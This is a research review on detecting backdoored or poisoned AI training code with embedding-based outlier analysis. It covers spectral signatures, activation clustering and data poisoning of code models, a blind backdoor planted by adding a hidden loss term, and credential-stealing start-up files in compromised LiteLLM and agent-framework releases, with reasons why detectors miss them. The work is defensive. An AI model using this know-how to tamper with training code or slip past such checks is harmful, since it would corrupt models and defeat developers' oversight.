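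½ · (√(2 × 0.0728) + √(2 × 0.0075))² ≈ 0.127

That would be fairly unusual. But these vectors have 2,304 coordinates, so a payload could move one in many directions, few of which point straight away from a given neighbour. A payload could even move the function closer to the other solution, reducing the distance to as little as 0.034.

A larger reference set would probably contain a closer neighbour, which would make small moves easier to notice. If the function were compared with its own previous version, the payload's move of 0.0075 would only need to be distinguished from the moves caused by ordinary edits, such as 0.0045 for formatting. Reuben and colleagues' results on ordinary C++ changes suggest that this would still be hard when there are thousands of harmless edits for each malicious one.

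### Adding foreign code and altering existing logic

These measurements suggest that outlier analysis will find code an attacker has added more easily than a change to existing logic. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared malicious additions with malicious alterations of the same size. The most direct support comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that adding inert code moved the vector further than rewriting loops and branches in every model they tested. Added code also brings its own names and operations. Code that opens a network connection inside a function for averaging numbers would add tokens that other averaging functions lack, whereas replacing `<` with `<=` leaves nearly every token unchanged.

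There are three reasons for caution. Sun and colleagues' alterations preserved the program's behaviour. An alteration that changed the behaviour might move the vector more, although Kapoor and Khan's results offer little evidence of this. Small additions may be as hard to find as alterations, since many security patches simply add a check. MSDT's weakest results were mostly for its longest payload, although copies of that payload may have made one another harder to detect. In training code, a flipped sign in a loss function would be an alteration, and a block that sends data elsewhere would be an addition.

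### Why a perfect model of normal code is not enough

A more accurate model of benign functions might not solve the problem. Many detectors estimate a density, which measures how tightly items are packed around each point, and treat items in low-density regions as anomalies. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that this can fail even if the density is known exactly, because density depends on how the items are represented.

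Suppose that each item has a single coordinate x between 0 and 1, with density p(x) = 2x. Items near 0 are rare, so a density-based detector flags them. Now replace x with z = f(x), where f is increasing. The new density is

p(z) = p(x) / f′(x)

where f′(x) is the slope of f. Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises. The table compares two items in three representations.

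| Representation | Density at the item x = 0.1 | Density at the item x = 0.9 | Which looks more anomalous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x = 0.1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | neither |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | x = 0.9 |

The items are the same in every row, and no information is lost, since anyone can recover x from x² or x⁴. The chance that an item has an x below 0.1 is also 1% in all three cases. But squaring x makes every item look equally normal, and raising it to the fourth power reverses the original order of which items look most normal.

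Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any continuous distribution, a suitable change of coordinates can give every point any chosen density, within mild limits. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if the vectors follow a standard bell-shaped distribution, for example, the anomalous items are not guaranteed to lie in its tails.

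They also give an example where the ordinary representation is misleading. In an image made almost entirely of near-black pixels, about one pixel in a thousand is white. The near-black pixels are spread over about a thousand times as many colour values as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. A perfect density model flags neither group, although most people would call the white pixels anomalies, and flags a certain shade of dark grey instead. Near-identical copies of a malicious function could escape a density-based detector in the same way.

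The theorems do not apply directly to a switch from one embedder to another. They assume continuous data and a change of coordinates that loses no information, but source code is text, and an embedder discards some of the information in it. This loss can make the choice of embedder matter even more, because a scoring rule can do little to separate two functions that have nearly the same vector.

A detector can avoid this dependence on coordinates by comparing two densities. If p is the density of benign functions and q that of suspicious ones, the detector can use the ratio p(x)/q(x). A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor at each point, so the ratio stays the same. But specifying q requires a guess about what malicious functions look like. Le Lan and Dinh see making this assumption explicit as an advantage.

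### Choosing an embedder

An embedder's ranking on code search is a poor guide to whether it suits this job. Sun and colleagues tested how often each model found a solution to the same problem in another programming language, and how often it found other code by the same author. Models that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −0.93. CodeR had a correct match in its top ten for 99.6% of searches by problem and 48.1% of searches by author. For Llama-Embed-8B, the figures were 14.2% and 97.3%.

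The better type of model probably depends on the reference set. If many people have written the same kind of function, a model like CodeR should place their versions close together, which reduces the spread among benign functions. In a project with one main author, a model like Llama-Embed-8B might make an outsider's code stand out more. Jina-Code-1.5B looks worth trying in the first case. It found the same problem in another language 98.5% of the time, but large insertions of inert code moved its vectors about four times as far as large rewrites of loops and branches.

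A reviewer can compare embedders by planting changes in trusted functions and calculating

R = typical distance moved by the planted changes / typical distance between benign functions in the reference set

If R is far below 1, most of the changes will be too small to distinguish from the variation among benign functions. The reviewer should calculate R separately for additions, alterations and harmless edits of the same size. Cosine distance is based on squared distance, so straight-line distance gives a higher R when the changes are small. In the *CreativeBench* figures, the shift from the short comment is 9% of the mean benign distance by cosine and about 30% by straight-line distance, so the reviewer has to use the same measure for every embedder.

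Adjusting the vectors can help too. In *Isotropy Matters*, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024) whitened the vectors, rescaling them to vary about equally in every direction. On a Ruby code search task, this raised Code Llama's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 is perfect) from 0.047 to 0.523. Whitening scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so it doesn't change which points have the lowest true density, but it does change which functions are near neighbours. After full whitening, straight-line distance equals the Mahalanobis distance between the original vectors.

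Another option is to train an embedder to separate functions by the differences that matter. *PatchCon* (2026) does this for vulnerabilities by giving extra weight to pairs of a vulnerable function and its patched version, which the model must learn to separate. Training may not fully solve the problem. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) describes patched functions that stay closer to vulnerable examples than to safe ones, and investigates them in an encoder trained to separate the two classes.

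*GraftyVul* (2026) embeds a summary of the code instead of the raw code, because embeddings of raw code mostly group programs by language and syntax. On a largely Python dataset, this raised the AUROC for distinguishing related and unrelated vulnerabilities from 0.624 to 0.761. A summary could help detect tampered training code if it mentioned the altered behaviour, but one that described only the function's main purpose would omit that behaviour.

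## Why are poisoned training examples often outliers, and does the reason apply to code?

Some of the best results for outlier detection come from the related problem of finding poisoned examples in a model's training data. On image datasets, one simple method removed nearly all the poisoned examples. But the method relies on a model that has trained on those examples and learned to act on them. An off-the-shelf embedder has not done this with the code under review, so it may not detect malicious functions as well.

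### Spectral signatures step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In a typical attack, they took 250 or 500 images from one class, such as aeroplanes, added a small mark to each, and labelled them as another class, such as birds. A network trained on this data still classified 92 to 93% of ordinary images correctly, but it usually classified marked aeroplanes as birds.

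The defender does not know which images carry the mark and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the internal vector R(xᵢ) that a late layer of the network computes for each image.
3. Centre the vectors by subtracting their mean, R̄.
4. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred vectors vary most.
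5. Give each image the score s(xᵢ) = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and train a new network from scratch.

For example, this works if the clean vectors in a class have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.25 in another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and lie 10 units away in the second direction. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 4.75, to the variance in that direction, so v points along it. On average, poisoned examples then score about 90 and clean ones about 0.5.

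If the poisoned examples lie only 3 units away, they add just 0.43 to the variance in the second direction. The first direction still has the most variance, so v does not capture the shift. The poisoned examples get ordinary scores and go undetected, even though they are six standard deviations from the clean examples in the second direction.

In a selection of eight attacks with 500 poisoned images each, the method left at most 7 poisoned images in the data. With 250 poisoned images each, it left none in four of the eight attacks and 57 in the worst. After retraining, the marked images fooled the new network about as rarely as they fool one trained only on clean data.

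### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the share of poisoned examples in a class, μ_D and μ_W the means of the clean and poisoned vectors, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If it holds, there is a threshold with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. The required distance grows quickly as the poison becomes rarer. The last column of the table gives the distance, σ/√(ε(1 − ε)), at which the poison adds as much variance as the clean data can have in any direction.

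| Poisoned share | Distance that guarantees separation | Distance at which the poison adds a variance of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 3.3σ |
| 5% | 11σ | 4.6σ |
| 1% | 24σ | 10σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ | 100σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its proof has to cover every possible distribution, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant. If both groups are bell-shaped with the same variance in every direction, a distance of 5σ is enough at a 5% poisoning rate. A suitable threshold would then misplace fewer than 2% of the examples in each group.

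The experiments probably did not meet the condition, which requires a separation of 8.1σ. Tran and colleagues report how far the poison shifted the mean of a class and how much the clean vectors varied. By these figures, if 500 of the 5,500 images in the class were poisoned, the marked aeroplanes were at most about 4σ from the birds, and the marked cars labelled "cat" were at most about 5.6σ from the cats. The method still removed nearly all the poison in attacks of this size.

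The last row matters most for malicious functions, because two in 20,000 make up 0.01%. Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so even a distance of 100σ would require the benign functions to have a standard deviation of at most 0.02 in every direction. They probably vary more than that in the direction where they vary most.

The finite-dataset version of the proof also requires the number of poisoned examples to grow with the number of coordinates in the embedding. With 768 coordinates, two poisoned functions are far too few. Spectral signatures therefore seem poorly suited to finding one or two tampered functions in a large code base, whereas kNN can flag a single function that lies far from everything else.

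### Why training on the poison helps

Tran and colleagues also applied the method directly to the pixels, but it failed because ordinary photographs differ so much from one another that a small mark hardly makes one stand out. In the network's later layers, however, the marked images separated clearly from the rest.

Their explanation is that training pushes the network to amplify the mark. A marked image of an aeroplane with the label "bird" does not look like a bird, so the mark is the best evidence for its label. The network reduces its loss by giving the mark a large effect on its internal vectors, which moves the vectors of poisoned images away from those of clean ones.

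This effect can outweigh a lot of variation among clean examples. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and poisoned it with marked images of cars. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

The embedder was trained on other code and was never rewarded for distinguishing a malicious function from benign ones, so its vectors lack the amplification that makes poisoned images easy to find. The function may still stand out because it contains unusual names or operations, but only as much as a harmless function with equally unusual contents.

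Retraining the embedder on the suspect code base might not help. code2seq learns to predict a function's name, and a tampered `get` function is still named `get`. The payload does not help predict that name, so training might even teach the model to ignore it. In a poisoned image dataset, by contrast, the label is wrong and only the mark predicts it.

No published experiment appears to have tested this argument directly by comparing an embedder before and after it has learned to act on malicious functions. Several studies of code models have tested parts of it.

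### Evidence from models of code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, trained models to predict a function's name from its body. They used a Java dataset and a Python dataset, each with about 500,000 functions. They added poisoned functions, each of which contained code that never runs and had a name the attacker chose.

A single direction often missed the poison. They therefore combined the projections onto the top k singular vectors:

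s(x) = √[ ((R(x) − R̄) · v₁)² + … + ((R(x) − R̄) · vₖ)² ]

They chose k = 10 and suggest that added code affects more directions than a coloured pixel does. In the earlier example with a shift of 3, a second singular vector would have revealed the poison.

The choice of internal vectors mattered at least as much. Neither word counts nor the model's token embeddings separated poisoned code from clean code. In a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens, the output of the encoder (the part that turns the input into vectors) revealed at least 97% of the poisoned functions in 14 of 16 tests.

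The same approach failed on code2seq, whose encoder output is a plain average of the path vectors. It found only 0 to 32% of the poisoned functions, although the model had trained on them and learned the backdoor. Removing the same number of functions at random would have removed 1.5 to 15% of the poisoned ones. Outlier analysis of the weighted averages that code2seq uses to choose each word of a function's name found 34 to 98%, and at least 93% when the poisoning rate was 5% or more.

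These results fit the amplification argument, because the trace was strong in the vectors the model used to produce the wrong name. They also show that training on the poison is not enough if the embedding averages the trace away. MSDT avoided that problem by using the weighted averages, but its code2seq model had not trained on the payloads as poison.

Some of the Python backdoors fit this explanation less well. They worked only 17 to 19% of the time, yet the encoder output still exposed more than 99% of the poisoned functions. A model can apparently separate poisoned examples from clean ones without consistently producing the backdoor behavior, so an attack's success rate doesn't reliably indicate how easy it is to detect.

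If amplification needs a trigger, poison without one should be harder to find. Cristina Improta tested such poison in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*. Each training example paired a description with Python code, and in the poisoned examples, working but insecure code replaced the safe version. Improta trained three models on 1,200 examples, with up to 20% of them poisoned. The table gives the results of spectral signatures on CodeT5+, the model on which they worked best.

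| Poisoning rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 14% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 21% | 21% | 0.21 |
| 15% | 25% | 42% | 0.31 |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 0.34 |

F1 rose because precision improved, mainly as a result of more of the data being poisoned. The method flagged about a tenth of the data each time, and recall did not rise. Improta instead attributes the rising F1 to the larger number of poisoned examples, which should make them easier to separate. At a 20% poisoning rate, flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.33, almost the same as the best result.

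Random flagging would have caught about 10% of the poison, so CodeT5+ did contain a weak trace of it. Recall on the other two models ranged from 2 to 12%, no better than chance. These results support the argument but don't settle it, because the paper reports the general quality of the models' code, not how often they wrote the insecure versions. The models may have learned little from the poison and so had little to amplify.

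Semgrep, a static analysis tool that matches code against rules for known weaknesses, did better than either method based on internal vectors. It found about 60% of the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate, but it also flagged 91 of 1,200 examples in the clean dataset. The insecure code belonged to known categories of weakness, which suits a rule-based tool.

### What labelled examples can add

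An off-the-shelf embedding can contain information about a malicious change even if an outlier detector cannot use it. Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, built CodeGarrison, a detector that learns from labelled examples. It combines embeddings from code2vec, CodeBERT and FastText (a simpler model that represents words by their parts). A neural network then uses the combined embeddings to classify each function as clean or poisoned.

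The CodeGarrison experiments used 250,000 Java functions, half of them altered with four attack tools. The alterations were meant to mislead models that process the functions, without changing what the functions do. CodeGarrison's average accuracy across the four tools was 93.5%. A version that used only CodeBERT's embeddings reached 92.5%, although CodeBERT had not learned to respond to the alterations.

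This counts against a strong version of the amplification argument, that embeddings reveal nothing unless the embedder has trained on the attack. But CodeGarrison learned which differences matter from about 100,000 labelled poisoned functions. An outlier detector has no labels, so it must treat every unusual difference as potentially suspicious. The attack tools were also designed to change models' predictions, so their alterations may affect embeddings more than a typical payload would.

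Ghannoum and Ghafari then left out one tool at a time during training and tested the detector on that tool's output. Accuracy was 92.5%, 95.1% and 93.8% for three of the tools but only 60.9% for the fourth, where guessing would give 50%. (One passage of the paper gives 68.6%, but the reported average of 85.6% matches 60.9%.) They explain that the fourth tool's alterations barely change the embeddings. Labels therefore helped detect a new attack only when it changed the embeddings in a similar way to known attacks.

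In the published counts, CodeGarrison caught 91.7% of the poisoned functions and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Half of the functions in this test were poisoned. If only 1% were, the same rates would mean that about 20% of the flagged functions were actually poisoned.

### Activation clustering and weak results on code search

Activation clustering is another way to look for poison in a trained model's internal vectors. It reduces the vectors to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters, usually with k-means. The smaller cluster is the suspected poison.

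K-means always returns the number of clusters requested, so it splits even a clean class in two. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which covers medical images, therefore flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. This reduces false positives on clean data but does not eliminate them.

With CodeT5+, one form of activation clustering flagged 61% of the examples in the clean version of Improta's dataset, and another flagged 1%. A defender who did not know which form to choose could discard most of a clean dataset. The best F1 on poisoned data was 0.40, at a poisoning rate of 20%.

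*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on models that find code from a written description. Neither method did usefully better than flagging examples at random. In 16 tests with several kinds of trigger, spectral signatures flagged 5–9% of the poisoned examples and 7–10% of the clean ones. Activation clustering flagged 4–33% of the poisoned examples, but in every test it flagged a larger share of the clean ones.

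These models were trained on poisoned data that contained triggers, so the degree of amplification must vary between models. The task may be part of the reason. A name-prediction model produces a specific wrong answer when the input contains the trigger, whereas a code-search model only has to move some code closer to certain descriptions. The models also differed in design and training, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

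### Better settings and actual protection

Poor settings explain some of the failures. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried 28 configurations of spectral signatures against nine attacks on models that summarise Python functions. The attacks combined three types of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

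After each removal step, Le and colleagues retrained the model and measured how often the attack still worked. In six of the nine cases, other configurations did better than the usual one (k = 10, removing 1.5 times the expected amount of poison). The table gives the remaining attack success rate for those six cases.

| Type of trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
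| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Randomly varied | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Randomly varied | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adapted to each function | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each function | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

In the 1% row, both configurations stopped the attack completely and differed only in their effect on summary quality. The best settings helped greatly against the randomly varied trigger at 5% but hardly at all at 10%. Le and colleagues found these settings by retraining the model and testing the known attack, which a real defender cannot do. The last column therefore shows what the method could achieve with ideal settings, which a defender should not expect to match.

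The best number of singular vectors, k, seems to depend on the poisoning rate. At 1%, using a k of 10 or more reduced attack success to 10.8% on average, compared with 97.8% for smaller values. At 5% and 10%, smaller values did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error. On the newer model Qwen2.5-Coder at a 1% poisoning rate, raising k from 10 to 50 halved the success of two attacks and left the third at 100%.

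Recall turned out to be a poor guide to protection. Its rank correlation with protection was 0.311, compared with 0.761 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If the method removes a share q of all the data and has recall r, the share of poison in the remaining data is

ε(1 − r) / (1 − q)

Whether a given recall is enough to stop an attack can depend on the initial poisoning rate. Suppose the method has 90% recall and removes 15% of the data. If 10% of the data was poisoned initially, about 1.2% of the remaining data is still poisoned, which is more than the 1% that was enough for every attack to succeed. If 1% was poisoned initially, only about 0.12% of the remaining data is still poisoned.

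Missing a malicious function may matter even more than missing a poisoned example, because a single tampered function can compromise a training pipeline, while a poisoned dataset can become harmless once only a few poisoned examples remain. A detector that finds nine out of ten malicious functions may therefore still not prevent the compromise, unless those nine lead a reviewer to the tenth.

### Poison or natural feature?

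*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic objection to treating poison as outliers. It argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

In their main example, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. But a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, and an unpoisoned dataset could contain many such pictures, so it is not obvious that a detector should flag them.

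A trigger can even exist without an attacker. A network trained on the unaltered ImageNet data can classify a whole picture as "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to it. The network has learned a real pattern in the data, but the pattern works just like a backdoor.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, stated or not. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's internal vectors. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not improve the model's performance on clean ones.

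They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature. A higher output means that the model is more confident in the example's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor must raise the output from a low value, g(0), without poison to a high value, g(p), with p poisoned examples. The average rise per example is (g(p) − g(0))/p, so the trigger's strength must reach at least that value at some point between 0 and p examples. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one instead.

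To test this, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each network on a random half of the data. They then estimated how much each training example affected the output for every other example. In seven attacks, the estimated strength of the trigger distinguished poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 97%. In the eighth, the AUROC was only 60.9%, because half of the data already contained enough poison for the backdoor to work fully, so one more poisoned example made no difference. Training each network on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

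Computing those figures to check the assumption requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The practical detector works without that knowledge and had an AUROC of 74 to 96%. After it removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained networks classified 83 to 85% of the marked images correctly in all eight cases. With spectral signatures, they classified 72 to 86% correctly in five cases but only 13 to 31% in the other three.

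The objection applies to code as well. A function that sends files to another computer may be backing up results or stealing them, and its embedding could be much the same in both cases, so a ranking alone can't establish which it is doing. But source code has an advantage over image data, because a reviewer can read the functions near the top of the ranking and find out where the files go.

The alternative assumption would be hard to apply to a training pipeline. A researcher can leave out any image and retrain the network, but a pipeline won't run without its loss function. Even if a function is optional, training thousands of models to measure its effect would cost far more than reading the code.

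### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Recent work suggests that poison can be much rarer than in most of these experiments. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, whereas earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the data. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

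If the number of poisoned documents is constant, a dataset 43 times as large has 1/43 the poisoning rate, ε. The distance that guarantees separation is proportional to 1/√ε, so it becomes about 6.6 times as large. A larger model might offset some of this by amplifying the trigger more, but the guarantee gets weaker just as datasets become too large to inspect by hand. Code bases probably have the same problem, since one malicious function may be enough in a project of any size.

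Two papers from late 2026 show further difficulties in screening data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful to small models.

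## Which backdoors in AI training code would stand out?

Outlier analysis should be better at finding credential theft than tampered training logic, because code that steals passwords looks out of place in an AI library, while code that changes what a model learns can look like any other training code. This holds only if the detector reads the file that contains the payload. In two attacks on popular AI packages in late 2026, a detector that reads only named functions would have missed the files that started the theft.

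### Two attacks through start-up files

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models. On October 21, 2026, attackers published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on PyPI. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), describes credential theft and remote code loading through start-up hooks, which are files that Python runs every time it starts.

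Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three files added to the release. A 12-byte start-up file imported a much larger file, which held the credential stealer as one long encoded string. Another start-up file launched a background process that repeated the theft every hour and ran new code from the attackers' server. Both start-up files ran whenever any Python program started, so a training run on the same machine would have triggered them even if it didn't use LiteLLM.

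None of the three files was in LiteLLM's public repository, so an outlier analysis of the public code would have found nothing, however good the embedding. The published source archive contained only one trace of them, an extra line in a settings file that made the build tool copy another folder into the finished package. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company accidentally made public in May and failed to revoke. The key eventually gave the attackers control of LiteLLM's repositories, and they redirected the release tool to their own malicious repository.

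The attack of November 17 was similar. It targeted agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, which has about 41,000 downloads a week (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*). Attackers uploaded two malicious versions through Microsoft's own PyPI account. *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) describes a one-line start-up file that imported a stealer under a name that suggested harmless diagnostics. The stealer collected passwords and access tokens, including Hugging Face tokens, and requested new tokens from cloud services. A stolen Hugging Face token may let an attacker replace models or datasets that training pipelines download.

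A detector that reads only named functions could not have read the one-line start-up files, because an import statement is not a function. It also could not have read LiteLLM's encoded stealer, because that file consisted of one instruction that unpacked and ran an encoded string. The agent-framework stealer contained at least one named function, which ran as soon as Python loaded the file. If a detector had scanned the installed package, it would probably have given that code a high outlier score, because few functions in an AI library search a computer for passwords. MPHunter, which clusters installation scripts, would probably have missed both attacks, because neither used one.

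Embedding whole files would solve part of the problem. A file with 22,000 bytes of mostly encoded text has little in common with the rest of a library, so its vector should lie far from the others. The one-line start-up file is harder to detect, because its content looks like any other import statement and only its existence is unusual. A list of new start-up files would be more useful here than an embedding.

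An earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March 2026, shows why a payload's location matters. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) reports that version 1.82.7 had its payload in an ordinary source file, which ran only if a program imported it, while version 1.82.8 had the payload in a start-up file. A detector that reads Python source files could have examined the payload in 1.82.7 but might have skipped the one in 1.82.8 because of its file type.

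A detector would also have to check each package before anyone installs it, because LiteLLM 1.107.0 was available on PyPI for only about an hour and three quarters, and the agent-framework versions for less than an hour. A weekly audit might still find the files, but the credentials would already have been stolen.

### Changing what the model learns

An attacker can tamper with the training logic without stealing passwords or contacting an outside server. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrate this most clearly in their experiments with the loss computation. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker does need to know the model's task and roughly what kind of data it will get.

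The altered code computes the usual loss. It also makes changed copies of some inputs, pairs them with the attacker's answers, computes a second loss on these pairs, and returns a weighted combination of the two losses. The optimiser is unchanged, but reducing the combined loss trains the model for the attacker's task as well as the intended one.

The table gives the accuracy of models trained with clean code and with altered code.

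| Intended task | Hidden task | Intended task, clean → altered | Hidden task, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | Answer "hen" when a small pattern is present | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Multiply the digits when a pattern is present | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Rate film reviews as positive or negative | Rate every review that mentions a certain name as positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |
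| Count faces | Identify particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |

Accuracy on the intended task fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, so an ordinary evaluation would not reveal the change. Anyone who wrote the name in a review would trigger the film-review backdoor, so the attacker did not need to alter the input.

This attack adds code, which should help an outlier detector. In a simplified example from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the clean training loop has 5 lines and the tampered one has 14. If an embedding averaged over lines, the added lines would make up 64% of the vector. Their share would be smaller in real training functions, which are longer, but the attack still changes far more code than flipping a sign does.

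However, the added lines apply a model to inputs, compute losses and combine them, as training code normally does. Legitimate programs do the same when they train one model for several tasks, and many also alter their inputs during training to make the model more robust. A credential stealer of the same length would search for files and open network connections, which computing a loss doesn't require. We should therefore expect the stealer to move the function's embedding further, although nobody appears to have compared the two.

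Small alterations would be harder to detect from the embedding but may have more visible effects. If someone flipped the sign of a loss, the model would usually train badly and its developers would notice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed extra code partly because they wanted the model to keep working. But a single changed comparison in a data filter could remove one category of examples while barely changing overall accuracy, so developers might not notice it.

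### What tests and reviews would catch

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that manual code review is the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks. They looked at fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, the three most popular repositories built on the neural-network library PyTorch. The repositories' tests checked only that the loss had the expected dimensions, not its value, so a tampered loss function would pass if it returned a single number, as it should. Testing the value is difficult because results on graphics processors vary from run to run.

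Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) agree in *Deep Learning Backdoors* that such an attack would pass unit tests, because the malicious loss is designed to preserve normal training behaviour. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) repeats the point about basic tests in major frameworks. But the original observation dates from about 2020, and the tests may have improved since.

Two later attacks on training code have different aims. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* shows that when many people train a shared model on their own computers and send in only the updates, a malicious server can alter the training code and reconstruct their private data from those updates. The attack in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) changes the loss function and the model's structure so that the finished model reveals more about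 which examples it trained on. Under its threat model, the victim runs the code in a secure environment where the code can only manipulate the model, so a reviewer who looks only for suspicious network connections or file access would find none.

### How varied is honest training code?

Whether a tampered function stands out depends on how much untampered functions differ from each other. Some training code is repetitive. *Clones in Deep Learning Code* (Jebnoun, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) compared 59 deep learning projects with 59 ordinary projects, all in Python, and found that clones (exact or similar copies of at least five lines) made up a larger share of the deep learning code. Smaller samples of projects in Java and C# showed no statistically significant difference.

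Jebnoun and colleagues then sorted the clones in six of the Python projects by purpose. Model construction accounted for 36%, and training and data preprocessing for 19% each. Across all 59 projects, near-copies with some added, removed or changed lines made up the largest share of cloned code.

A detector can compare a function with its copies, but how much this helps depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a project has ten near-copies of a data-preparation function, and someone tampers with another copy. The project also has a harmless copy with a new option, and a custom loss function unlike its other functions. The distances in the table are invented, and the LOF scores assume that each function is about equally far from all its neighbours.

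| Function | Distance to its neighbours | Distance between those neighbours and their own neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten near-copies | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Tampered copy | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Honest copy with a new option | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Custom loss function | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |

kNN gives the custom loss by far the highest anomaly score and the tampered copy a low one, because the tampered copy has close neighbours. If the project had 200 benign one-off functions like this loss, all of them would rank above the tampered copy. LOF ranks the tampered copy at the top, but it gives the same score to the benign copy with a new option.

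Since near-copies are the most common kind of clone, ties like this one would probably occur often. Jebnoun and colleagues also found that near-copies carry a higher risk of bugs than other clones. When a developer fixes a bug in one copy and forgets the others, the outlier is the only correct copy.

Loss functions are likely to cause many of the false alarms. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that the loss computation depends on the model, the data and the task, and that each of the three repositories has several specialised versions. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* describes custom losses as common and so complex that ordinary users can hardly inspect them. MSDT did poorly on function names with varied implementations, so it would probably do poorly on loss functions too.

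The clone study measured similarity in the text of code, and was done before AI assistants wrote much of that code. No published study appears to have measured how far apart the embeddings of benign training functions are, so it is uncertain how much these functions repeat one another and how much they vary.

### Predictions for each part of the pipeline

The last column of the table contains predictions based on results from ordinary software and the evidence above on how training code looks. No experiment on training code has tested them.

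| Part | Example of a malicious change | Addition or alteration | Comparable functions | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and start-up files | A new file that steals credentials | Addition | Few | Function detector misses start-up files; file detector probably flags a large payload |
| Data loading | Code that sends data elsewhere, or a changed rule for choosing examples | Either | Many for standard formats, few for custom filters | Probably flags foreign code in standard loaders; probably misses a changed rule |
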